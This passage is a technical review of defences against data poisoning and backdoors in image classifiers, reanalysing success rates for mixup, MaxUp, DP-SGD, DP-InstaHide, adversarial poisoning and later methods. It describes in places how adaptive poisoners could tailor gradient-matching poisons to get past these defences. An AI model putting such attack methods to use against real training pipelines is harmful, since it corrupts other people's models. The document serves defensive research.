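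The adapted attack succeeded 81% of the time against cutout, even though the trainer also places cutout's blank square at random, so the hidden position is probably not the main reason CutMix resists the attack. CutMix also removes more of the image. With the paper's settings, its rectangle covers an average of about 32% of the picture, compared with about 19% for the usual 16×16 cutout square, not counting any part that falls outside the picture. CutMix then fills the hole with part of another image and changes the label to match, which may matter more than where the hole is.

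The hidden position also doesn't explain why the adapted attack did worse than the unadapted one, because the cuts are equally unpredictable in both. The simplest explanation is chance, since the difference is only three runs out of 20. Alternatively, training the surrogate with CutMix may make good poisons harder to find.

A poisoner who knows that the trainer uses CutMix can still use an ordinary surrogate, so CutMix should be judged against the better of the two attacks. That attack succeeded in 75% of runs, which would make CutMix no better than mixup. If the two attacks are equally good, the best estimate of their success rate comes from combining the results, which gives 27 successes in 40 runs, or about 68%.

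### What 20 runs can show

Borgnia and colleagues say that they averaged all the results over 20 runs, so every success rate should be a multiple of 5%, but several are not. Their follow-up gives some of the same results with more digits, including 72.73% for adapted mixup and 5.26% for unadapted MaxUp, and repeats the 81.25% for adapted cutout. With 20 runs or fewer, these rates can only be 8 of 11, 1 of 19 and 13 of 16, respectively. Some runs may have crashed or not finished in time, but neither paper explains why they are missing. If the missing runs were unusual in some way, the averages could be biased as well as imprecise.

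The next table uses these counts and assumes 20 runs for the rest. The 95% intervals are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. The last two columns give p-values from Fisher's exact test, where a p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two true success rates were equal.

| Augmentation | Unadapted, 95% interval | Adapted, 95% interval | p-value, unadapted vs adapted | p-value, adapted vs crops and flips only |
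| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crops and flips only | 70–97% | 70–97% | – | – |
| Mixup | 26–66% | 43–90% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Four-way mixup | 1–24% | 34–74% | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Cutout | 39–78% | 57–93% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| CutMix | 53–89% | 39–78% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 1–25% | 8–42% | 0.34 | below 0.001 |

Two of the ten comparisons are clear. Preparing for four-way mixup helped the poisoner, and MaxUp protected against this adapted attack. The p-value of 0.03 for four-way mixup's protection is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one value below 0.05 by luck. Four-way mixup probably still protects somewhat, but the data are also compatible with very little protection.

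The increases for mixup and cutout are what one would expect if preparation helps, though either could be chance. The increase for MaxUp from 5% to 20% could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether preparing for MaxUp helped.

MaxUp and plain cutout use the same kind of blank squares, but the adapted attack succeeded in 13 of 16 runs against cutout and 4 of 20 against MaxUp (p < 0.001). MaxUp's protection therefore seems to come from training on the worst of four versions, not from the squares. The evidence that MaxUp protects better than four-way mixup is much weaker (p = 0.048).

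If Borgnia and colleagues used the same targets for both attacks, a target-by-target comparison would be more sensitive than these tests, but they did not publish results for individual targets. That comparison would still not settle the CutMix question, because even if only three targets changed, all in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.25.

### The cost in accuracy

Mixup, cutout and CutMix each lowered accuracy on clean images by only about half a percentage point, consistent with the phrase "Without an Accuracy Tradeoff" in the 2020 paper's title. But none of them clearly protected against the adapted attack. Across all three, the attack succeeded in 33 of 47 runs, compared with 18 of 20 for crops and flips alone, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

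Four-way mixup and MaxUp, the two augmentations that did best against the unadapted attack, lowered accuracy more than the others, by 4.6 and 6.0 percentage points. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary model makes about 790 mistakes, compared with about 1,260 with four-way mixup and about 1,400 with MaxUp. Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge the loss for four-way mixup, despite the claim in their title that there is no accuracy tradeoff. In the abstract of the 2021 version, they instead describe "only a small accuracy trade-off". The original claim fits their backdoor tests better, since CutMix raised accuracy in those tests.

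The accuracy loss may be partly due to short training, since the networks made 40 passes through the data and heavily augmented training often needs more. Longer training might recover some of the accuracy, but it would also give the network more time to learn from the poisons, and neither paper tested this.

Borgnia and colleagues attribute MaxUp's success to its smoothing of the decision boundary, but the accuracy figures also suggest another possible explanation. The adapted attack succeeds least often against the three methods with the lowest accuracy (MaxUp, four-way mixup and DP-SGD with more noise), so perhaps these networks simply learned less from all their training data, including the poisons. One could test this by stopping ordinary training early, at about 86% accuracy, and checking whether the poisons still work. If they did, the smoothing explanation would be much more plausible.

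### Comparison with noisy gradients

The first table confirms that DP-SGD greatly weakens gradient matching only when it also greatly reduces accuracy. With a noise level of 0.01, the model was nearly as accurate as usual, but the adapted attack still succeeded 86% of the time. With a noise level of 0.05, the attack succeeded 40% of the time and accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. With MaxUp, the attack succeeded 20% of the time and accuracy fell by six points, so MaxUp did better on both measures than DP-SGD at the higher noise level. Four-way mixup also reduced accuracy less than the noisier DP-SGD, but the attack succeeded more often against it.

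One reason to be cautious about this comparison is that the DP-SGD results probably come from a different set of runs. Rates of 77%, 86% and 1% are impossible with 20 runs, but they match 62, 69 and 1 successes out of 80 with the decimals dropped. Geiping and colleagues used 80 networks, eight for each of ten targets. If the DP-SGD rows used the same setup, they cover more trained networks but fewer targets than the other rows, and the targets may be different.

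The poisoner also adapted to DP-SGD, by adding noise to the poison gradient during the search. For the augmentations, Borgnia and colleagues mention only retraining the surrogate, so DP-SGD may have faced a more thorough attack than MaxUp did.

The experiments also did not use proper differentially private training, which requires the trainer to limit the size of each example's gradient before adding noise. This is impractical with ResNet-18 because its batch normalisation processes the images of a batch together. The trainer instead limited the size of the combined gradient for each batch of 128 images. A poison with a large gradient could still determine most of the combined gradient's direction, so the formal privacy guarantee does not apply. These results are evidence about training with noisy gradients, but only weak evidence about how well a differentially private model would resist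 poisoning.

The follow-up paper by Borgnia and colleagues makes the gap between DP-SGD and mixup look wider. Its table of competing defences lists poisoning success rates of 86.25% against DP-SGD and 5% against four-way mixup, but the first number matches the adapted attack from 2020 and the second is for the unadapted attack. The adapted attack succeeds 86% of the time against DP-SGD and 55% against mixup, while the unadapted attack succeeds 77% and 5% of the time. The same table covers three filters that look for poisoned images by their internal representations. Two of them left the success rate at 90% or more, and the third, activation clustering, lowered it to 30%. Going by the paper's description, the attack was not adapted to the filters.

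### Easy and hard targets

Averages over random targets also hide how much targets differ, as Xu and colleagues found with their 900 attacks on planes. The success rate also depends on the wrong label. Among the ships they tested, it averaged 67% for the hardest wrong label and 93% for the easiest. For cats, the range was only 92% to 99%.

Suppose a tester draws 20 attacks at random from a population like the one on planes, where about 17% of attacks were hard, meaning they succeeded less than 40% of the time. On average, three or four of the 20 will be hard, but about one draw in nine will contain at most one hard attack, and about one in eight will contain six or more. If each augmentation were tested on its own set of targets, part of the difference between two rows could be due to chance in which targets were drawn.

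The intervals given earlier already allow for variation in target difficulty, as long as every run used a new, independently drawn target. They don't for the DP-SGD rows if those come from ten targets with eight networks each. Networks trained against the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so these 80 networks carry less information than 80 separate targets would.

The intervals don't show how the successes are spread across targets. Borgnia and colleagues trained only one network per target for each augmentation, so a 20% success rate against MaxUp could mean that every target has a one-in-five chance of being misclassified, or that a fifth of the targets fail every time and the rest are safe. The results of Xu and colleagues make something closer to the second reading plausible, although they did not test MaxUp. The difference matters because a poisoner can often choose the target.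 Someone who wants to get a bag past a luggage scanner may not care which bag it is, and could pick one that is easy to poison. A defence that reduces the attack's average success rate to 20% might give no protection against that person.

Choosing the right target can help the poisoner more than altering more images. Xu and colleagues compared ten targets that clean models nearly always classified correctly during training with ten that they rarely classified correctly. For the first group, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. For the second group, a budget of 0.1% gave a 70% success rate.

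Predicting which ordinary images are vulnerable is harder. In a random sample of 200 planes, the correlation between how consistently clean models classified an image and how often gradient matching succeeded was only −0.14. The measure separates the extremes well but is a weak predictor for the images in between, and it was unreliable on TinyImageNet. A trainer therefore can't use it reliably to identify the images at risk. A poisoner needs it less, because they can try the attack on their own models first and keep the target that works best.

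Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, but the targets that are easiest to attack are a more demanding test of a defence. Such a test of MaxUp would use targets that undefended poisoned models nearly always misclassify, with several networks trained for each target to see whether MaxUp protects any of them.

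## Mixup with added noise and its privacy guarantee

A better attack could overturn the test results for mixup and MaxUp. In *DP-InstaHide*, their 2021 follow-up, Borgnia and colleagues looked for a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoner knows. They averaged several training images, added random noise, and proved a limit on how much the result can depend on any one image, but at the noise levels they tested, that limit is far too loose to rule out poisoning. The experiments are more encouraging, but hard to judge because the paper does not describe the attack.

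### Why privacy limits poisoning

Differential privacy is a standard for procedures that use personal data. A procedure meets it if changing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any outcome, so that nobody can learn much about that person from the outcome. Formally, a random procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{M}(D')\in S\big)-\delta\;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr\big(\mathcal{M}(D)\in S\big)$$

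for every set $S$ of outcomes and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, changing one example can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely, while at $\epsilon = 5$ it can make it 148 times as likely. The term $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions, and it is zero in *DP-InstaHide*.

The same property limits a poisoner. If one altered example can multiply the probability of an error by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, then $l$ altered examples can multiply it by at most $e^{l\epsilon}$. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, expressed this as a bound on the attack cost, which measures how far the trained model is from what the poisoner wants. If $J(D)$ is the average cost with clean data and $J(D')$ the average cost with $l$ poisons, then for costs that are never negative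 and $\delta = 0$,

$$J(D')\;\ge\; e^{-l\epsilon}J(D).$$

The bound holds even if the poisoner knows the whole training set, the training method and the noise distribution, as long as the actual noise values stay secret.

If the cost is 1 when the attack fails and 0 when it succeeds, the average cost is the failure rate. The usual budget of 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 poisons. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, 500 poisons could reduce the failure rate to $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, of its original value, so the attack could succeed more than 99% of the time. At $\epsilon = 0.001$ the factor is 0.61, so the attack could succeed at most about 40% of the time.

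Ma and colleagues also proved a version for negative costs, which can give a much tighter limit for targeted poisoning. If the cost is −1 when the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, the success rate can be at most $e^{l\epsilon}$ times the rate at which clean models make the same error. If that rate is 1%, then 500 poisons can raise it to at most 1.65% at $\epsilon = 0.001$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the limit is 148%, which is uninformative because no success rate can exceed 100%. The formula guarantees that 500 poisons cannot push a 1% error rate above 10% only if $\epsilon$ is at most about 0.0046.

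(*DP-InstaHide* misprints the version for negative costs, with $e^{-l\epsilon}$ where Ma and colleagues have $e^{l\epsilon}$. As printed, it would mean that adding poisons makes the attack less likely to succeed.)

### Averaging images and adding noise

The method's name comes from InstaHide, a 2020 scheme for hiding private training images. InstaHide averages a few images and multiplies the result by a random mask, but Carlini and other researchers soon reconstructed the originals. Random augmentation stopped their attack, but *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* presented one that works despite it. Borgnia and colleagues replaced the mask with random noise, which made a formal guarantee possible.

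To make one training example, the trainer picks $k$ different images at random, averages them with equal weights and adds noise:

$$z=\frac{1}{k}(x_1+\dots+x_k)+\eta.$$

The trainer draws the noise $\eta$ separately for every pixel value from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and whose density falls in proportion to $e^{-|\eta|/\sigma}$ on either side. The scale $\sigma$ sets how strong the noise is. If the trainer makes $T$ such mixtures from $n$ images, the theorem gives a guarantee with

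$$\epsilon \;=\; T\log\!\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}+\frac{k}{n}\,e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big)\;\le\;\frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

The theorem assumes that, for any two images, the absolute differences between their pixel values sum to at most 1.

The proof considers a single mixture and asks how much it depends on one image, $x_0$. The trainer includes $x_0$ with probability $k/n$. If the mixture does not contain $x_0$, then removing that image from the dataset makes no difference. If it does, replacing $x_0$ with another image moves the average by at most $1/k$. Over that distance the density of Laplace noise changes by a factor of at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$. With $p(z)$ for the density of a mixture from the full dataset and $q(z)$ for the density without $x_0$, these two cases combine to

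$$\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}+\frac{k}{n}e^{-1/(k\sigma)}\Big)q(z)\;\le\; p(z)\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}+\frac{k}{n}e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big)q(z).$$

The logarithm of the right-hand factor is the privacy loss from one mixture. The losses from separate mixtures add up, which gives the factor $T$. A model trained only on the mixtures has the same guarantee, because training cannot recover information that the noise has hidden.

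The trainer adds noise to the images but not to the averaged labels, so the theorem does not cover a poisoner who changes labels. This matters little for gradient matching, which does not change labels.

### How much mixing helps

Mixing helps because each image contributes only $1/k$ of the average. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and no mixing, swapping one image can change the density of the result by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. In a four-way mixture, the factor is only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6. The simple bound $T/(k\sigma)$ is therefore $k$ times smaller than it would be without mixing. This is the basis for the claim by Borgnia and colleagues, repeated in a 2022 workshop version, that mixing makes the guarantee "at least k times stronger" than a naive mechanism's.

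The claim depends on what counts as the naive mechanism. The paper compares mixing with adding noise to each image separately. It correctly gives $\epsilon = 1/\sigma$ for the latter and states that the theorem recovers this value at $k = 1$. The simple bound recovers it only if $T$ is also 1. With 50,000 mixtures, the bound is $50{,}000/\sigma$ at $k = 1$, and mixing four images lowers it to $12{,}500/\sigma$. Adding noise once to each of the 50,000 images without mixing would still give $1/\sigma$, because changing one image would affect only one of the results.

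The claim also fails under the exact formula. Each image is $k$ times fainter in a mixture, but it also appears in $k$ times as many mixtures, and the two effects cancel. The privacy loss per mixture is at least $\frac{k}{n}\times\frac{1}{k\sigma}=\frac{1}{n\sigma}$, which does not depend on $k$. With as many mixtures as images, the total is at least $1/\sigma$, so in this accounting mixing never gives a better guarantee than plain noise of the same scale. Mixing may still help under definitions that allow a small $\delta$, since the guarantee then doesn't have to hold for the worst possible run of random draws.

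### The guarantee for CIFAR-10

For example, four-way mixup might add noise of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is 16/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a black image and a white one are 3,072 apart. To meet the theorem's assumption, the trainer has to divide everything, including the noise, by 3,072, which gives $\sigma \approx 0.00002$. Then $1/(k\sigma)$ is 12,240, and with $T = 50{,}000$ mixtures $\epsilon$ is about 6 × 10⁸.

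The paper's chart of theoretical guarantees shows much smaller values, on an axis labelled from 5 to 5 million, for mixtures of one to eight images and noise from 4 to 32. For these settings, the exact formula gives values from 14 to 2.6 million if the noise stays on the 0-to-1 scale, without the division by 3,072, which fits the axis. With the division, the values run from about 150 million to 10 billion, too large for the axis. Borgnia and colleagues therefore seem to have left out the rescaling their theorem requires.

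This also exaggerates the benefit of mixing. At a noise level of 16, mixing four images instead of using one lowers the unscaled $\epsilon$ from about 256,000 to 211, a factor of more than 1,000. After rescaling, the improvement is only about fourfold.

Another problem is that Borgnia and colleagues set $T$ to 50,000, which is enough for one pass through CIFAR-10, but their networks made 40 passes. With new mixtures on every pass, $T$ would be two million and $\epsilon$ 40 times larger, because each new mixture reveals a little more about the images in it. A trainer could avoid this by making 50,000 mixtures and reusing them on every pass, but would then lose the variety that makes augmentation useful.

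Other assumptions make $\epsilon$ larger than it needs to be. The theorem allows one image to appear in all 50,000 mixtures, which will never happen in practice. If the trainer used each image in exactly four mixtures, $\epsilon$ would fall to 4 × 12,240 = 48,960. The theorem also allows the poisoner to replace an image entirely, while a perturbation bound of 16 allows only about a sixteenth of that change. The next table shows how much these choices matter.

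| Calculation for four-way mixup with noise of 16 | $\epsilon$ |
| --- | --- |
| Without rescaling, 50,000 mixtures | 211 |
| With rescaling, 50,000 mixtures | 6.1 × 10⁸ |
| With rescaling, new mixtures on each of 40 passes | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| With rescaling, each image in exactly four mixtures | 48,960 |
| The same, with a perturbation bound of 16 | 3,072 |

All of these values are far above 0.0046. Even at 211, the bound of Ma and colleagues would allow a single poison to cut the attack's failure rate to $e^{-211}$ of its original value, which is no protection. To reach 0.0046 with 50,000 mixtures, the trainer would need noise about 670,000 times a pixel's whole range, or about 42,000 times after allowing for the perturbation bound, and no classifier could learn from such images.

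The guarantee is this weak because differential privacy assumes an observer who knows everything except the noise, including the exact poison to look for. In an equal four-way mixture, a perturbation of 16 shrinks to 4, while Laplace noise with a scale of 16 has a standard deviation of about 23. The noise hides the poison well at any one pixel, but an observer who knew the pattern could add up the evidence from all 3,072 values, and the total would be almost ten standard deviations above the noise. A network in training isn't given the pattern, so the noise may disrupt its learning of the poison much more than the theorem guarantees.

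Experiments by Ma and colleagues also suggest that the theory is pessimistic. They attacked two kinds of differentially private training for simpler models, which add noise either to the function the trainer minimises or to the finished model. Their attacks worked when they could alter enough examples, but did less damage than the bound allows. They left open whether better attacks would close the gap.

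In *DP-CDA*, Saha, Tonoy and Imtiaz (2024) mix images within a class, add Gaussian noise to both images and labels, and prove a tighter guarantee that allows a small $\delta$. They also found that, for a given dataset and level of privacy, the trained model is most accurate at a particular number of mixed images. But their aim was to publish data safely, and a useful guarantee against 500 poisons needs an $\epsilon$ of a few thousandths. At $\epsilon = 20$, for example, a single poison could multiply the probability of an error by up to $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million.

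### Tests with an adaptive attack

Borgnia and colleagues also tested mixup with noise against an adaptive gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, using the same range of mixtures and noise levels as in the theoretical chart. They write that the theory predicts the results "surprisingly well". Their evidence is that attacks succeed less often with more mixing and more noise, but one would expect that from dilution alone, without any privacy theory. The axis for success rates is labelled from 20% to 90%, so even mixing eight images with noise of 32 does not seem to have stopped the attack completely.

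The best result came from MaxUp, which the theorem does not cover. The adaptive attack had a 0% success rate against MaxUp with cutout and added noise of 16, compared with 20% against MaxUp alone. If this result comes from 20 runs, like most of the paper's others, the true success rate with noise could be as high as 16% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The improvement over MaxUp alone could also be chance, since the difference between 4 and 0 successes out of 20 has a p-value of 0.11.

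It is also unclear how much the noise reduces accuracy. The paper reports accuracy with noise only in a chart, where the axis for error on clean images is labelled from 10% to 30%. Borgnia and colleagues had measured an error of 14% for MaxUp without noise and 8% for ordinary training. Unless the noise improved accuracy, the error for MaxUp with noise was at least six percentage points higher than for ordinary training, and possibly as many as 22. Even a six-point increase is hard to reconcile with the abstract's "small accuracy trade-off".

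The more serious gap is that neither the full paper nor the 2021 workshop version explains what is improved in Borgnia and colleagues' "improved adaptive attack". They may have trained the surrogate on noisy mixtures, added noise while optimising the poisons, or both.

The poisoner could easily add noise during the search by mixing every poison with random partner images at each step, adding fresh Laplace noise and computing the gradient on the result. Unlike a crop, the noise does not move or remove any pixels, so the poisoner can work out the correction for each pixel almost as if the noise were absent. However, strong noise makes each gradient less reliable, so the search may need many more steps or several noise draws per step. When Geiping and colleagues cut the search for crops and flips from 250 steps to 50, the success rate fell by more than half. A search that is too short could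 therefore make noise look like a complete defence.

The ImageNet experiment doesn't fill this gap, because it used neither noise nor an adaptive attack, and the poisoner altered only 0.01% of the images, or about 130. With ten trials each, only the drop from 90% to 30% with four-way mixup is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02, compared with 0.14 for two-way mixup).

Later work gives some reason to doubt that noise alone is enough. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* cites an earlier finding that small random noise fails to stop poisons and lowers accuracy, and warns that large noise can also harm accuracy. Its defence therefore uses two kinds of noise. After about five passes of training, the trainer computes a fixed perturbation for each image, making it as large as possible without exceeding a set bound or noticeably changing the model's prediction. The trainer then adds this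 perturbation and a little fresh random noise each time the image is used. The idea is that a poison has to produce a very specific gradient, which even a modest change to the image can disrupt.

A poisoner who knows the method can estimate the fixed perturbations with a surrogate model and design poisons that still work after the trainer adds those perturbations. The paper acknowledges this and relies on the random noise to stop an adaptive attack, but the earlier work had found small random noise ineffective on its own.

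## Training on poisons made during training

Of the augmentations that Borgnia and colleagues tested, MaxUp, which trains on the worst of four random versions of each image, did best against an adapted attack. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, from early 2021, introduces a defence called adversarial poisoning, in which the trainer searches for a harmful version instead of drawing versions at random. For every batch of images, the trainer runs a poisoning attack and then trains the model to classify the results correctly. The defence stopped all 20 gradient-matching attacks in the paper's main test, even though the poisoner had prepared for it. Later researchers objected that it takes too long and lowers accuracy, but their own measurements on CIFAR-10 support the first objection much better than the second.

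### How the trainer makes the poisons

The method adapts adversarial training, the standard defence against inputs altered after training. In adversarial training, the trainer uses gradients to find the small change that most increases the loss on an image, then trains on the changed image. Gong and colleagues describe MaxUp as a "lightweight" variant of this because it replaces the gradient search with a few random draws.

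A poison is harmful because of what it does to the model's answer on a different image, so the trainer needs both poisons and targets. Each training step has four parts:

1. The trainer draws a batch and splits it at random. Each image becomes a poison with probability $p$ and a target otherwise.
2. The trainer chooses a wrong label for the targets. For gradient matching, this is the most common label among the poisons, because a real poisoner also alters images from the class that the target should be mistaken for.
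3. The trainer runs the attack, changing the poisons so that training on them would push the model towards the wrong label for the targets.
4. The trainer puts the batch back together, with the correct label on every image, and updates the model.

With batches of 128 images and $p = 0.75$, an average batch has 96 poisons and 32 targets. The model therefore sees far more poisons than the 1% that a real poisoner might add. In symbols, the trainer approximately solves

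$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_p+\Delta_p,\theta),y_p\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t+\Delta_t,\theta),y_t\big)\Big],$$

where $x_p$ is a poison, $x_t$ is a target, and $y_p$ and $y_t$ are their correct labels. The changes $\Delta_p$ and $\Delta_t$ are the ones that minimise the attack's own loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x_p+\Delta_p,\,x_t+\Delta_t,\,\theta)$. For gradient matching $\Delta_t$ is zero, since the poisoner never alters the target. For a simple backdoor the trainer skips the search and pastes a random patch on both groups. If the attack's loss is just minus the model's loss on the two images, the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

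The defence probably works because a gradient-matching poison pushes the weights as a mislabelled target would, while the correctly labelled target in the same batch pushes them back. Over many batches, the model should settle on weights that give such poisons little influence over other images. The paper's plots of the network's internal representations are consistent with this explanation. In an undefended network, the poisons cluster opposite the target and the decision boundary bends to put the target in the wrong class. In the defended network, the poisons still cluster but the boundary stays where it was.

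Ordinary adversarial training seems to be much less effective. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, gradient matching still succeeded in 60% of trials with ordinary adversarial training, compared with 75% with no defence. That version of adversarial training lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so it may have been mild. Still, the result suggests that the defence's effectiveness depends on what the trainer searches for, as well as how hard the trainer searches.

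### Tests against a prepared poisoner

The table shows the main results from the workshop version of the 2021 paper, with $p = 0.75$ for targeted attacks and $p = 0.5$ for backdoors. In fine-tuning, the trainer continues to train all of an existing network, while in transfer learning, the trainer retrains only the last layer.

| Attack | Type of training | No defence | Adversarial poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
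| Gradient matching | from random weights | 90% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | fine-tuning | 75% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | transfer learning | 100% | 10% |
| Feature collision | transfer learning | 100% | 15% |
| Convex polytope | transfer learning | 90% | 40% |
| Backdoor patches | from random weights | 87% | 13% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | transfer learning | 56% | 25% |

The paper used 20 trials per attack, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The standard errors for convex polytope are consistent with ten trials rather than 20, which would make its 95% interval 17–69%.

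The gradient-matching test used the same network, dataset, budget and perturbation bound as the tests of mixup and MaxUp, so the results are fairly comparable. Adversarial poisoning clearly did better than four-way mixup (p < 0.001). Four of 20 adapted attacks succeeded against MaxUp, and adversarial poisoning's advantage over it could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Adversarial poisoning also seems to reduce accuracy less than MaxUp does. A later paper reports 87.97% accuracy for $p = 0.75$ after 40 passes through the data, compared with 86.05% for MaxUp.

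The poisoner adapted the attack by retraining the surrogate with the same defence and settings as the trainer. The poisoner had adapted to MaxUp in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer. The test favoured the poisoner in one respect, because a real poisoner would rarely know every setting.

But this was only one way to attack the defence. Running the defence during the search as well only weakened the attack. The paper attributes this to gradient masking, meaning that the gradients no longer show which changes would help, although such changes may exist. A more determined poisoner could average the gradient over many simulated training batches at each step, or match gradients on several defended surrogates at different stages of training, but the paper describes neither method. It also doesn't separate cases where the trainer used the poisoner's own attack to make the training poisons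 from cases where the trainer used a different one. A real trainer would have to guess which attack the poisoner would use.

In the transfer-learning tests, the poisoner knew the defended network exactly, and three of the targeted and backdoor attacks in the table still succeeded at least 15% of the time. Some of the protection in the other tests may therefore come from the poisoner having only an imperfect copy of the defended network. That can't explain all of it, because gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against undefended networks whose weights the poisoner knew no better.

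### Accuracy and computing time

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, argued that adversarial poisoning drastically lowers accuracy and is too slow for large datasets. They retested it on 100 sets of gradient-matching poisons with a perturbation bound of 8, training for 40 passes. The *Friendly Noise* paper retested it on 20 sets with a bound of 16, training for 80 passes. The next table gives both papers' results, with times in hours and minutes on one graphics processor.

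| Retest | Defence | Success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 passes, bound 8 | none | 25% | 92.48% | 0:15 |
| | $p = 0.25$ | 4% | 91.48% | 1:53 |
| | $p = 0.5$ | 1% | 90.67% | 2:02 |
| | $p = 0.75$ | 0% | 87.97% | 2:26 |
| 80 passes, bound 16 | none | 75% | 93.50% | not given |
| | $p = 0.25$ | 15% | 93.27% | 2:39 |
| | $p = 0.5$ | 10% | 92.83% | 3:41 |
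| | $p = 0.75$ | 0% | 91.29% | 4:30 |

"Drastically" seems too strong for CIFAR-10. At $p = 0.75$ the loss was 4.5 percentage points after 40 passes but only 2.2 after 80, so stopping early probably caused part of the larger loss. A trainer could also use $p = 0.5$, where the loss was 0.7 points in the longer test. Two of 20 attacks succeeded at that setting and none at $p = 0.75$, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

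The objection is stronger for harder data. On TinyImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that adversarial poisoning at $p = 0.5$ lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5%. It also lowered the success rate of bullseye polytope from 40% to 0%, but they tested only ten sets of poisons. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves, for a simpler class of models, that adversarial training weakens poisons by making the model less sensitive to changes in its input, and derives an explicit trade-off. However, the proof covers poisoning with many copies of a mislabelled image, not gradient matching.

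The complaint about time is better supported. Adversarial poisoning took between seven and ten times as long as ordinary training, because the trainer has to run a new attack for every batch. With batches of 128, 40 passes through CIFAR-10 require more than 15,000 attacks. MaxUp is much faster. If computing a gradient takes about twice as long as computing an output, training on the worst of four copies should only double the time each step takes.

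Whether a tenfold increase in training time is practical depends on the model. A standard run of 200 passes on CIFAR-10 took 78 minutes, so training with the defence would take about 12 hours, which is inconvenient but feasible. For a model that already takes a month to train, the same increase would rule the method out for nearly everyone.

Neither retest describes poisons adapted to adversarial poisoning. The retests are good evidence about accuracy and time, but they add little to the 2021 paper's evidence on protection against a poisoner who has prepared for the defence.

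### Faster replacements

Yang and colleagues proposed EPIC, which removes suspicious images during training. They found that when training starts from random weights, the attack needs only about 8% of its gradient-matching poisons, or 40 of 500, to succeed. The gradients of these poisons become unlike those of other images in their class, so EPIC periodically drops images whose gradients are isolated. In the 40-pass test, 2.7% of attacks succeeded against the mildest version of EPIC. The model's accuracy was 90.92%, and training took 22 minutes. Adversarial poisoning at $p = 0.5$ gives about the same protection and accuracy, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this older method can offer an equally good trade-off, so EPIC's main advantage is speed.

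EPIC has had less adaptive testing than the method it was meant to replace. Yang and colleagues suggest that a poisoner could make poisons whose gradients cluster together, and argue that this would be hard, but they did not try it. EPIC also removed more than 19,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in gradient-matching tests by Han and colleagues (2026). Their own method removed fewer than 900, but it needs some images that an expert has already checked.

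The defence in *Friendly Noise* also stopped all 20 attacks in the 80-pass test, with slightly higher accuracy than adversarial poisoning at $p = 0.75$, and took 37 minutes instead of four and a half hours. The paper then tested an adaptive version of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack based on gradient matching. The attack succeeded 22% of the time when the poisoner ignored the defence and 31% when the poisoner added both kinds of noise during the search. *Friendly Noise* concludes that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, because the difference is within the margin of error. But that margin is about nine points on each figure, so the test can't rule out a substantial benefit from adapting, and the adaptive attack still succeeded nearly a third of the time. The paper also doesn't mention retraining the surrogate with the defence, which had been the best way to attack adversarial poisoning.

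*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) cleans the images before training. A network compresses each image into entries from a list of 512 learned codes and rebuilds the image from them, which removes fine detail that the codes cannot represent. Gradient matching and bullseye polytope never succeeded against it on CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed above 91%. A poisoner who knew the method could try to optimise poisons through the compression, but this would be hard because the choice of nearest code changes abruptly and provides no useful gradient. A failed adaptive attack would therefore be weak evidence that the defence is secure, for the same reason as with adversarial poisoning.

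### MaxUp against an attack on overall accuracy

All these tests used poisons that cause errors on one image or on images with a trigger. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested MaxUp against poisons meant to lower overall accuracy and found that the defence made almost no difference.

The poisoner trains a second network to turn ordinary images into poisons. At each step, the poisoner updates this network to raise the model's loss on held-out images, accounting for how the poisons will change the model's weights. The poisoner keeps the labels correct and adds poisons equal to 3% of the training set. The test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

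| Model | Accuracy without poisons | Drop without MaxUp | Drop with MaxUp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 points | 2.77 points |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 1.50 points | 1.50 points |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 points | 1.11 points |

The poisons more than doubled the convolutional network's mistakes on the 10,000 test images, from 87 to 198, even though the drops in accuracy look small. Lu and colleagues do not describe any preparation for MaxUp, so the defence failed even against an unprepared poisoner.

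They suggest that MaxUp failed partly because their poisoner accounts for the trainer retraining the model. This can't explain why MaxUp did better in the earlier results, since gradient matching also targets a model that has yet to be trained, and MaxUp protected well against it even after the attack was adapted.

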